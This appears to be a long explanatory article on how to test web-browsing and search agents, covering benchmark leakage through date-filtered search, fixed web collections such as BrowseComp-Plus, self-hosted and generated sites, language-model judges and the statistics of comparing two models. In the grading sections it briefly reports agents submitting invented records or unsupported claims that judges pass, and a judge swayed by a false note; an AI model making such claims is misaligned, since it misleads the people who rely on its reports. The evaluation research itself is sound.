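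Subtracting the closed-book score from the normal one is a poor measure of search skill, because a model that knows more has less left to gain. On BrowseComp, search added 28.5 points to MiniMax's 44.5% and 49.4 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 20.4%. It is fairer to divide each gain by the share of questions that the model couldn't answer from memory:

$$\frac{28.5}{100 - 44.5} = 51\%, \qquad \frac{49.4}{100 - 20.4} = 62\%.$$

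DeepSeek still comes out ahead in search, though by less than the raw gains suggest. MiniMax has the higher total score (73.0% against 69.8%, again counting the best of four attempts). The baselines weren't quite equal, because the team switched off DeepSeek's reasoning for the closed-book runs but didn't control MiniMax's. With reasoning on, DeepSeek might have answered more questions from memory, which would make its advantage in search smaller.

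## Replacing the live web with a fixed copy

Content drift and leaked answers are problems mainly because the model searches the live web. A tester can restrict what the model can reach there, or replace the web with something that doesn't change. The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the one closest to the live web.

| Option | What stays the same | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
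| Search limited to pages before a date | the cut-off date, but not the pages or their ranking | recent pages |
| A stored collection of real pages | the pages, and the search results if the tester runs the search engine | current facts, working forms and buttons, most of the web |
| Self-hosted copies of sites | the pages, the data behind them and the effect of each action | the variety of real sites, and obstacles such as CAPTCHAs |
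| Generated sites | the same as for self-hosted copies | real sites altogether, though the builder can imitate some obstacles |

### Search limited by date

The easiest option is to keep the live search engine but limit results to pages from before a certain date. This works if the search engine dates pages correctly and old pages stay unchanged. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that neither condition holds.

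The study used 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, such as whether another country would join NATO before 2024. For each question, it ran 10 to 20 searches, limited to pages from before the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages. A language model then rated how much information from after that day each page contained.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
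| Questions with at least one page that gave a major hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are fairly reliable. They matched people's ratings on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

Later information got through the filter in several ways. A missile database from 2017 passed although its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. An article from 2016 had a box of related stories that included one about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal later information. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was none by 2024.

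El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by giving gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major hints or the answer.

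This probably overstates the effect in a normal run. All 93 questions had at least one page with the answer, and in the last condition the model received only the leaking pages. On average, 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages for each question gave the answer. A model that opened ten of those 100 pages at random would find an answer about 23% of the time, though search engines tend to put the most relevant pages first.

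Forecasting is also harder to test than most browsing tasks, because any later news about the event can reveal the answer. The filter should work better for a tester who only wants to keep out copies of a benchmark, because the pages it needs to catch are mostly new. But it would still let through an old article with the answer in a comment. Leaks are also more common with older cut-offs. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information with a 2021 cut-off, compared with 27% with a 2025 cut-off.

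Testers can add other checks to the search engine's date filter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also uses a language model to screen the results, puts date limits on the other tools, and blocks sites that publish the outcomes. None of these checks corrects the search ranking, which reflects what became important later. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the COVID-19 pandemic returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only afterwards. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or stored copies of pages with known dates.

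### How BrowseComp-Plus built its collection

BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is the best-known stored collection for testing search agents. It keeps BrowseComp's questions but replaces the web with 100,195 documents. It was difficult to build because BrowseComp includes questions and answers but doesn't list the pages that support them.

The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. The model had to split the question into clues and name a page for each. One question, for example, asks for a publication on culinary traditions with three co-authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*, and the evidence is the publication's page and two pages about its authors.

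| Step | Questions left | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | |
| o3 looks for evidence | 1,142 | o3 gave no answer or a badly formatted one |
| A program downloads the pages | 1,005 | at least one page was invented or couldn't be downloaded |
| People check the evidence | 830 | the pages didn't support every clue, or the question had another fault |

Fourteen students did the checking, which took more than 400 hours. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the pages. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. In spot checks, the students agreed with one another over 80% of the time.

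A collection with only supporting pages would be too easy to search. The team therefore had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for each one and stored up to 100 results per search. Many of these pages cover the right subject without answering the question. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the answer, and 76 distracting ones.

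### The search engine as a hidden part of the score

All the models search the same documents with the same search tool, so a tester can change only the search engine. The team compared a keyword search engine with a neural retriever, which turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and matches them by meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in August 2025.

| | No search | Keyword | Neural |
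|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Every model did better with the neural retriever, but some improved more than others. With keyword search, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the four models below it in the table, but it lost to all four with the neural retriever. It also made the fewest searches of the eight models, which may have limited its gain. So even on a fixed collection, the ranking of the models can depend on the search engine.

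With Google's search API, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, about 4 points above keyword search and 10 below the neural retriever. One model's score on these questions can therefore vary by 14 points depending on the search tool, which published results often don't name. The comparison doesn't prove that the neural retriever is better than Google's, because Google searched the whole web and the neural retriever searched only 100,195 documents.

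A stored collection with marked evidence also shows why a model failed. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. When it had to search for them with the neural retriever, it answered only 35.4% correctly. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the evidence, or from seeing only the start of a document. Adding a command for reading whole documents raised its score with search to 43.6%.

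With the neural retriever, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120b found nearly the same share of the evidence (51% and 53%), but gpt-oss-120b's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher. A tester couldn't make this comparison on the live web, because the full set of supporting pages is unknown there.

### The leaderboard

Tevatron, a project that develops retrieval software, hosts the official leaderboard. By June 2026, the top entry had reached 87.59%, according to *R&D Benchmarks 2024-2026* from LightOn, a French AI company. That entry pairs GPT-5 with a small LightOn retriever. The table shows it and some others, with details from Tevatron.

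| Model | Search system | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LightOn's Reason-ModernColBERT | 87.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | openJiuwen-deepsearch | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread, entered by Agentica | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread, entered by Mixedbread | 74.1 |
| GPT-5 | the neural retriever from the original tests | 71.7 |
| GPT-5 | keyword search | 57.6 |

The last two figures are slightly higher than in the original tests because the leaderboard has changed its judge. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* explains that GPT-4.1 might not remain available, so new entries get their main score from Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights.

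GPT-5's scores in the table span 30 points, and the smaller GPT-5-mini beats most of them. The leaderboard therefore ranks whole systems, and an entry's position is weak evidence of how good its model is. Even the model and the retriever together don't determine the score. Agentica and Mixedbread used the same pair but scored 4 points apart, with Agentica making 45 searches per question and Mixedbread 21. With keyword search, gpt-oss-120b scored 29.2% in August 2025 and 43.6% that December, when it searched more than twice as often. The leaderboard's data has a column for the harness, but in an April 2026 copy it was empty for every entry.

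The highest published score is newer and comes from outside the leaderboard. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.9% for GPT-5.4 in November. Its harness retrieves 300 passages for each search, selects at most ten with a more precise matching model, and returns only the most relevant snippet of each. GPT-5.4 can then request more text around a snippet, and the harness doesn't repeat snippets. In two other harnesses that searched the same index of passages, GPT-5.4 scored 91.5% and 84.7%.

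The effect was even larger for an older model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B. It scored 44.5% with the neural retriever in September 2025 and 80.1% in the CORE harness, well above GPT-5's original result. The two tests used different judges, but changing the judge has usually moved scores on this benchmark by only a point or two. Comparing models on a fixed copy of the web is fair only if they also use the same search engine and harness.

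A score of 94.9% leaves little room for improvement. *FineVerify* (2026) examined 200 of the questions and confirmed errors in ten, such as evidence that contradicts the answer or a second valid answer. At that rate, about 42 of the full 830 questions would be faulty, which is as many as GPT-5.4 got wrong. The faulty questions may not be the ones it missed, but small differences between top systems may now reflect errors in the benchmark.

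### What the collection leaves out

The team dropped 436 of BrowseComp's questions, just over a third, and kept those for which o3 or a student could find the evidence and a program could download it. The remaining questions may be easier on average than the dropped ones. A tester could check this by running one model on both groups with the same live search engine.

Another concern is that o3 proposed the evidence, although people later edited or replaced many of its pages. Chen and colleagues accept that the collection may favour pages that o3 finds easily, which could help models that search in a similar way. o3 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, do lead the original results by a wide margin. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about the same as the Claude models, so the collection doesn't seem to favour OpenAI's models in general. o3 and GPT-5 also answered far more questions correctly without searching,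 which Chen and colleagues take as a possible sign that BrowseComp was in the two models' training data.

The size of the collection is a more serious limitation. Finding six documents among 100,195 is much easier than finding them on the web, and *From Crawled to Published* (2025) notes that the answer typically appears in two documents per question, and sometimes in as many as ten. Two larger collections give some idea of what happens when there is more to search. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on both, with these results in percent:

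| Harness | 100,195 web pages, 830 questions | 6 million Wikipedia articles, 232 questions | 553 million documents, 57 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7 | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| OpenResearcher | 91.5 | 42.7 | 56.1 |
| CORE | 94.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 |

All three harnesses scored far lower on the larger collections, but size can't be the only reason. The scores are lowest on Wikipedia, even though the largest collection has about 90 times as many documents. The questions differ between the columns, and some sets are probably harder than others.

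CORE's lead over OpenResearcher grows from 3.5 points on the smallest collection to 12.3 on the largest, and Vuong and colleagues conclude that precise search matters more in larger collections. This is plausible, but scores above 90% leave little room for a large lead, and 12.3 points on 57 questions is only seven questions.

The 553 million documents come from ClimbMix, a collection that Nvidia assembled for training language models, so nobody chose them to fit BrowseComp's questions. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked which BrowseComp-Plus questions these documents could answer. They kept 80 questions after agents and people confirmed the evidence for every clue. Of these, 43 needed changes, such as clearer wording or the removal of a clue.

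With plain keyword search, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 questions correctly, Gemma 4 31B 27.5% and Qwen 3.5 9B 16.3%. A current model can evidently find obscure facts among hundreds of millions of documents with a very simple search engine. But GPT-6.1 Sol also answered 52.5% correctly without search, since a fixed collection doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. To isolate the effect of collection size, someone would have to run the same questions, models and harness on both the small and the large collection.

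A fixed copy of the web, however large, lacks some features of the live web. BrowseComp-Plus stores text, so it can't test whether a model copes with interactive pages, videos or badly converted PDFs. A model also can't fill in a form or place an order there, so such tasks need working sites.

### Self-hosted copies of sites

WebArena provides such sites. The tester hosts them and can restore their software and data after each run, so one model's orders or posts don't affect the next model. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the tasks and people completed 78.2%, according to Yuan and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 has since come within about 10 percentage points of the human score.

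The main criticism of WebArena is that its sites are too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie banners or slow connections. Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes agents look more robust than they are. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, adds that some of WebArena's goals are artificial and that agents can exploit shortcuts that real sites don't offer. The sites also take some effort to host, since the copy of Wikipedia alone needs 89 GB.

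At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Garg and colleagues presented a benchmark of 112 tasks on replicas of 11 well-known services, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. Prices, stock and dates never change, and the model is already logged in. Each replica stores its state in the visitor's browser, so many testers can use one public copy without affecting one another. To grade tasks that require actions, a program compares the stored state before and after the run.

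Replicas also let testers create situations they can't arrange on a real site, such as a slow connection or an error during a booking. In the 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41.1% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.4% and GPT-4o 14.3%. The first two differ by only three tasks. The replicas have no CAPTCHAs, so these scores don't show how often an agent would get stuck on the real services.

*TimeWarp*, from March 2026, uses self-hosted sites to study how changes in web design affect agents. Each site has six designs based on archived pages. Older designs may put the search box at the bottom of the page or leave out the table of contents, and present-day ones can have pop-up advertisements. Each design has the same 231 goals, giving 1,386 tasks. On the live web, design and content change together, so a tester can't separate their effects this way.

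The study showed that a redesign can reverse a ranking, and it also tested a remedy. People corrected a written plan for each training task using one version of a site, and a stronger model then followed the plan in all six versions. Training small models on the successful runs raised Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. This suggests that practice on several designs makes a model less dependent on any one of them. Part of the gain, however, comes from a training method that teaches the model to write down its reasoning, plans and notes.

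### Generated sites

Building a replica by hand takes a lot of work. WebForge, which Yuan and colleagues released in April 2026, automates the process. One agent plans a task, another builds a site for it with real product data and text, and a third adds pop-ups, cookie banners and network delays. A fourth agent carries out the planned solution in a browser and rejects the task if the solution doesn't lead to the expected answer within 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check.

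The planning agent sets seven aspects of difficulty separately, including the depth of navigation and the amount of reasoning. Combined into three levels, they separate the models clearly, as these success rates in percent show:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 82.1 | 58.0 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7 | 74.7 | 48.1 | 69.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 66.4 |
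| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 65.9 | 31.1 | 59.5 |

The first three models are within 2 points of one another on the easy tasks but almost 19 points apart on the hard ones, so a test set of easy tasks would have hidden most of the difference.

Each site is a folder of files that opens in any browser, so it is much easier to share than WebArena. New tasks are also easy to produce, which helps when old ones leak. But generated sites are the furthest from the real web. They have only the pop-ups that a language model added, and their layouts may be more regular than those of a site that many people have changed over the years. A site may also be easier for a model to use if a related model built it. The fourth agent confirms only that a task is possible, not that anyone would want to do it or that success on it predicts success on a real site.

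### Training on a fixed web

The best evidence that skills carry over from a fixed web to the live one comes from training. In *DR Tulu 2* (2026), Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a small search agent at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). An agent explored a set of documents and wrote training questions about them. The team then predicted which searches a model would make for each question, ran them once on the live web and stored the pages. During training, the model searched only these stored pages.

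Before training, the model answered 27.5% of the test questions correctly on the live web. Training with live search raised this to 35.4%, and training with simulated search raised it to 38.2%. The simulated searches cost $17.52 instead of $4,548, and the waiting time per run fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

Earlier studies found that agents trained on local collections did worse than those trained on the live web. The new method may have closed the gap because its collection contains the pages a model is likely to look for. With the same training questions, it produced better results than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

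This result supports using fixed webs for training much more directly than for testing. A training environment works if the model does better on the live web afterwards, and the team measured this. A test has to rank models correctly, and two models could both improve after simulated training but still rank differently in a simulated test and a live one. The study used the live web for its final measurements.

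One of its findings is that agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. This suggests that a poor search engine can be useful in training because it makes the task harder, even though it can change the ranking in a test, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To support fixed tests directly, researchers would have to run many models on both a stored collection and the live web, with the same questions and harness, and compare the two rankings. GPT-5's score of 59.9% with Google is a start, but comparing rankings requires results from more than one model.

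### Choosing between live and fixed

Testers should use a fixed web to test claims about models or harnesses, and the live web to test claims about performance on today's web. They should use both when a ranking from a fixed web will decide which model to use on live sites.

Testers should compare models' search ability on a stored collection, where every model gets the same pages. They should use at least two search engines, because the choice of engine can change which model scores higher, and publish closed-book scores alongside the results. The same applies to measuring how much a new retriever adds. For tasks that involve purchases, bookings or messages, self-hosted or generated sites have the further advantage that mistakes do no harm.

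A company that wants to know whether a finished product can book flights has to test it on live sites, as far as it safely and legally can. A replica can't show how often those sites block the agent, and a stored collection can't contain this week's fares. Date-limited search is useful mainly for filtering out some pages published after the cutoff date, alongside other checks. It is not a good compromise between the live web and a fixed copy, because the pages and rankings still change.

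Using both doesn't have to double the cost. The tester can run every model on the fixed web, then run only the leading two or three on a smaller set of live tasks, with their runs interleaved and completed within a few days. If the order is the same, the ranking is more likely to hold in practice. If it changes by more than chance would explain, the tester should choose a model by the live result and can use the fixed web to help explain the change. For example, giving the losing model the pages it needed shows whether it failed to find them or failed to understand them. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the pages it needed for the 34 questions it had missed across their four sets, it answered 32 correctly.

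## Grading the runs and deciding whether a difference is real

A run on the live web or a fixed copy produces a log, some screenshots and perhaps an answer. A judge uses these to grade the run as a pass or a fail, and the tester then decides whether one model's extra passes are more than luck. The judge's mistakes affect that decision, and collecting more runs doesn't remove them.

### Four kinds of judge

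| Judge | What it checks | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the final answer against a stored one | rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Check of the final state | the site's data after the run | rejects a success that the tester didn't foresee |
| Language model with a rubric | the log, screenshots and answer against written criteria | accepts unsupported claims or overlooks evidence |
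| Person | usually the same material | misses details, or draws the line differently from other people |

Exact matching works well when a task has one short answer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran GAIA's grading program on test submissions written for five types of answer. The program accepted every correct answer, including versions with different spacing, capitals or units, and rejected every plausible but invented one.

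Checking the final state works well for tasks that change something. For example, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench compares the shop's database after the run with the correct one. In 5 of its 115 retail tasks, the database should stay unchanged and no answer is needed, so a model that does nothing passes them.

State checks more often err by being too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) had people re-examine Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They found no false passes, but two annotators identified 37 and 35 successes that the grading scripts had rejected. In one case, the agent had added a column at position D, and the script checked only column C. In another, the agent had typed shell commands instead of using the program's menus. Such scripts disadvantage models that often take unusual routes.

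AgentRewardBench, published in 2025, is a set of 1,302 web-agent runs that experts reviewed. The web benchmarks' own rule-based grading counted fewer of these runs as successes than the experts did.

For open-ended tasks on live sites, testers mostly use a language model to grade the runs, and people check a sample. The model needs criteria that reward correct results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a points scheme in its own benchmark that checked the format of the submitted records and the agent's report about them. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

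### How far model judges agree with people

AgentRewardBench also tested 12 language-model judges. None exceeded 70% precision, according to Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were failures by the experts' labels. The experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, but their labels also depend on the definition of success. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures under their own, stricter guidelines.

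In BrowserArena, users vote on which of two runs is better or call a tie. Anupam and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the original users on 68% of tasks and o4-mini on 58%. With only 25 tasks, the margin on the 68% is about 18 points either way. The majority vote of new human raters matched the original votes 63.2% of the time, no better than GPT-4o. When the team excluded ties, the majority matched every time. People mostly agreed on which run was better but not on whether the two were close enough to call a tie. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it received only the text log, without the animated screen recording.

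Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, released a newer judge, the Universal Verifier, in April 2026. It writes the criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies them in one call tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, so it doesn't miss a decisive screenshot in the middle of a long run. It checks separately for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the basket.

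The team compared it with WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, the judge from Online-Mind2Web. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small browsing model from Microsoft. The table shows each judge's two kinds of error, measured against human labels.

| Judge and its model | Failures passed, 140 runs | Successes rejected, 140 runs | Failures passed, 106 runs | Successes rejected, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
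| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the old judges a newer model mainly made them stricter: they passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it still rejects nearly a third of successful ones, so the scores it gives tend to be too low.

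The 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks are the fairer test of the Universal Verifier, because the team developed it on the other 140. Even on these runs, the comparison somewhat favors the verifier, since the annotators worked from its criteria. Its agreement with the annotators was about as high as their agreement with one another. When the annotators then read its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier had probably found mistakes that they had missed, although some annotators may simply have deferred to it.

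The old judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, agreed with people 85.3% and 85.7% of the time in earlier tests, but only 48% and 64% of the time on the 106 runs. A judge's accuracy on one agent's runs is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another's.

*WebRetriever* (July 2026) reports the highest published agreement, 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web runs, for its judge NavEval, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. NavEval also reads the requests that a page sends to its server, so it can confirm that a search filter took effect, which is often hard to see in a screenshot. The 97.0% figure comes from the developers' own test, on runs from three older agents.

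### When a judge's errors favour one model

An agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors raise or lower the measured success rate. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, or 86%. It rejected 14 successes and passed 7 failures, so the measured success rate was 4.7 percentage points too low. If all 21 errors had been rejected successes, the rate would have been 14 points too low with the same 86% agreement.

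Suppose that a model truly succeeds on a share $s$ of tasks, and that the judge passes a share $\alpha$ of its failures and rejects a share $\beta$ of its successes. Its reported score is then

$$s(1-\beta) + (1-s)\alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for two models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. For WebVoyager's original judge on the 140 runs, this factor is $1 - 0.45 - 0.24 = 0.31$, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 6. The models would stay in the same order, but the gap might be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

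If the judge's error rates differ between models, the models' ranking can change too. *WebRetriever* reports that one GPT-4o judge agreed with people on 85.0% of Agent-E's runs and 76.0% of Browser Use's. Rosset and colleagues show how much the judge can matter by grading the same WebVoyager runs twice.

| | Fara-7B | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own judge | 74.6% | 90.6% | 16.0 |
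| Universal Verifier | 37.9% | 71.0% | 33.1 |

The gap doubles although neither agent did anything differently, and the larger gap isn't necessarily the true one. If the Universal Verifier had the same error rates on GPT-5's runs as on Fara-7B's, GPT-5's true success rate would have to be above 100%. The verifier's error rates must therefore differ between the two agents' runs, so a tester needs to measure them separately for each model compared.

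A judge may also favor models from its own maker. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded conversations about customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. *GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges. The Claude judge gave higher scores than the GPT judge, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others on a seven-point scale. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

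These results don't prove favouritism in every case, because a judge may rate its own model family higher when that family really did better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons don't separate the two explanations. Using judges from two makers helps, but people still have to grade a sample to determine which judge is right.

The evidence can also be biased. OSU NLP, the group that runs the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, tells testers to show the judge only the agent's actions and not its final response, because invented claims in the response lead to many false passes. That rule suits tasks where the actions show success, but a judge can't grade a factual question without seeing the answer.

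A judge that inspects the result for itself can still be misled by a false claim. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges each confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows. One had also received a false note from a supposed expert saying that the run had failed. That judge lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the run.

### Eleven judges and the same runs

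*The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* (Zunic) describes how the company Browser Use measured the effect of the choice of judge on scores in the company's own test. Browser Use had 11 judges grade the same 104 finished runs by GPT-5.5. All 11 passed 48 runs and all 11 failed 9, but they disagreed on the other 47. The success rate was 83.7% under the most lenient judge and 62.5% under the strictest.

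Some of these disagreements have no clear answer. One task was to open a recommended "space" on a site and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The page of recommended spaces required a login, so the agent used another public space and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six failed it.

Zunic recommends scoring runs from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail, because a tiny change in the judge's opinion can flip the verdict on a borderline run. When a single judge graded the same runs four times with one supposedly irrelevant setting changed, the pass rate varied by 20 percentage points and the average score by half a point. Browser Use had earlier chosen pass-or-fail verdicts in *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) because language models tended to give middling scores to successes and failures alike.

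Both observations may be correct. A judge that gives nearly every run a 60 produces a very stable average that is a poor measure of the models. Stability is useful only if good and bad runs get clearly different scores, so a tester should compare the half-point variation with the gap between models, not with the 20 points.

Zunic also recommends running the judge three times and taking the median, which removes most of the random variation. The median can't correct an error that all three runs share, and it can discard the right verdict when only one run catches that the agent set a price filter to $20,000 instead of $2,000. Browser Use tried having a fourth model settle such disagreements, but that model's decisions varied so much that the final score became less stable.

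### A worked comparison of two models

BU Bench V1 has 100 difficult tasks on live websites, 20 from each of five sources, including GAIA and BrowseComp. In June 2026, Browser Use ran Claude Fable 5 on it with its own open-source harness. According to Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Fable passed 80 tasks and GPT-5.5, the next-best model, passed 68. Fable passed 23 of the 32 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed. It follows that both models passed 57 tasks, both failed 9, and only GPT-5.5 passed the other 11.

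| | GPT-5.5 passed | GPT-5.5 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable passed | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Fable failed | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. The variance of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks is $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of two independent scores add up. Multiplying the square root of the sum by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin:

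$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{100}} = 0.120.$$

The gap is 12 points, plus or minus 12.0, so the range runs from almost exactly zero to 24.

Both models attempted the same tasks, however, and a paired calculation uses that. Score each task +1 if only Fable passed it, −1 if only GPT-5.5 did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is $(23 - 11)/100 = 0.12$, the same gap as before. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, which gives a margin of

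$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34 - 0.12^2}{100}} = 0.112.$$

The range is now about 1 to 23 points. Pairing helps most when two models succeed on the same tasks, because the difficulty of the tasks then cancels out. It helped little here because the models shared 57 successes, close to the 54 or so expected if their results were unrelated ($0.80 \times 0.68 \times 100$). If Fable had passed all 68 of the tasks GPT-5.5 passed plus 12 more, the gap would have been the same, but the margin of error would have been only 6.4 points.

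These margins use an approximation that works best with many tasks. An exact test needs only the 34 tasks that one model passed and the other failed. If neither model were better, each of those tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 23 to 11, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{34}}\sum_{k=23}^{34}\binom{34}{k} \approx 0.058.$$

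This is slightly above the conventional limit of 0.05, although the paired range just excludes zero. The two methods give different answers only because the result is so close to the limit. Fable is probably better on tasks like these, but the evidence isn't strong enough to support Browser Use's statement that Fable is "clearly better", and the size of its lead is very uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that every verdict is right. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, comes from neither model's maker, but it agreed with human graders on 87% of 200 runs. At that rate it would misjudge about 13 runs per model, which is as large as the gap between the two models.

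Many of these errors should cancel out, but perhaps not all. Yue writes that the judge differed from people only on partial successes and technicalities. Browser Use reports that GPT-5.5 often failed by leaving multi-part tasks unfinished, and those runs are the hardest to grade. If people overturned two of GPT-5.5's failures among the 23 tasks, the split would be 21 to 11 and $p$ would rise to 0.11.

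People could review both runs of all 34 split tasks in a few days. They should also check a random sample of the other 66, because a wrong verdict there can hide a real difference between the models.

### What repeated runs add

A model can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next with nothing changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, from September 2026, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, with the same harness, settings and model playing the customer. The first run scored 0.733 (11 tasks) and the second 0.867 (13 tasks). Only two tasks changed result, both from fail to pass. If the runs had come from two different models, a leaderboard would have shown a lead of 13 points.

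Total scores vary less on larger tests, but results on single tasks still vary a great deal. Zunic reports that GPT-5.5 attempted 106 tasks five times each and solved about 89 per round. It passed 64 of them every time, never passed 2, and sometimes passed the other 40. A tester who took the best of five attempts at each task could therefore report 104 successes instead of 89. That score counts the tasks solved at least once in five attempts, not the average solved per round, so it isn't comparable with another model's score from a single run.

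Repeated runs make a comparison more precise, but only up to a point. With $n$ tasks and $k$ runs of each task by each model, the variance of the gap is roughly

$$\frac{T}{n} + \frac{R}{nk}.$$

$T$ measures how much the models' true difference varies from task to task, and $R$ measures the random variation between runs. Extra runs reduce only the contribution of $R$, so the tester needs more tasks to reduce that of $T$.

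For BU Bench V1, $T + R$ is about 0.33. If both models vary as much as GPT-5.5 did on the 106 tasks, $R$ is at most about 0.18. Five runs per task would then reduce the margin from 11.2 points to about 8.4, and no number of runs would bring it below about 7.6. This estimate is rough because the variation was measured on a different set of tasks. Running every task once with Fable cost $580.87, so five runs would cost about $2,900. Running 500 similar tasks once each would cost about the same and reduce the margin to 5 points.

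The margin from $T$ matters for claims about web tasks in general. A company that cares only about these 100 tasks can ignore that margin, and repeated runs then help much more.

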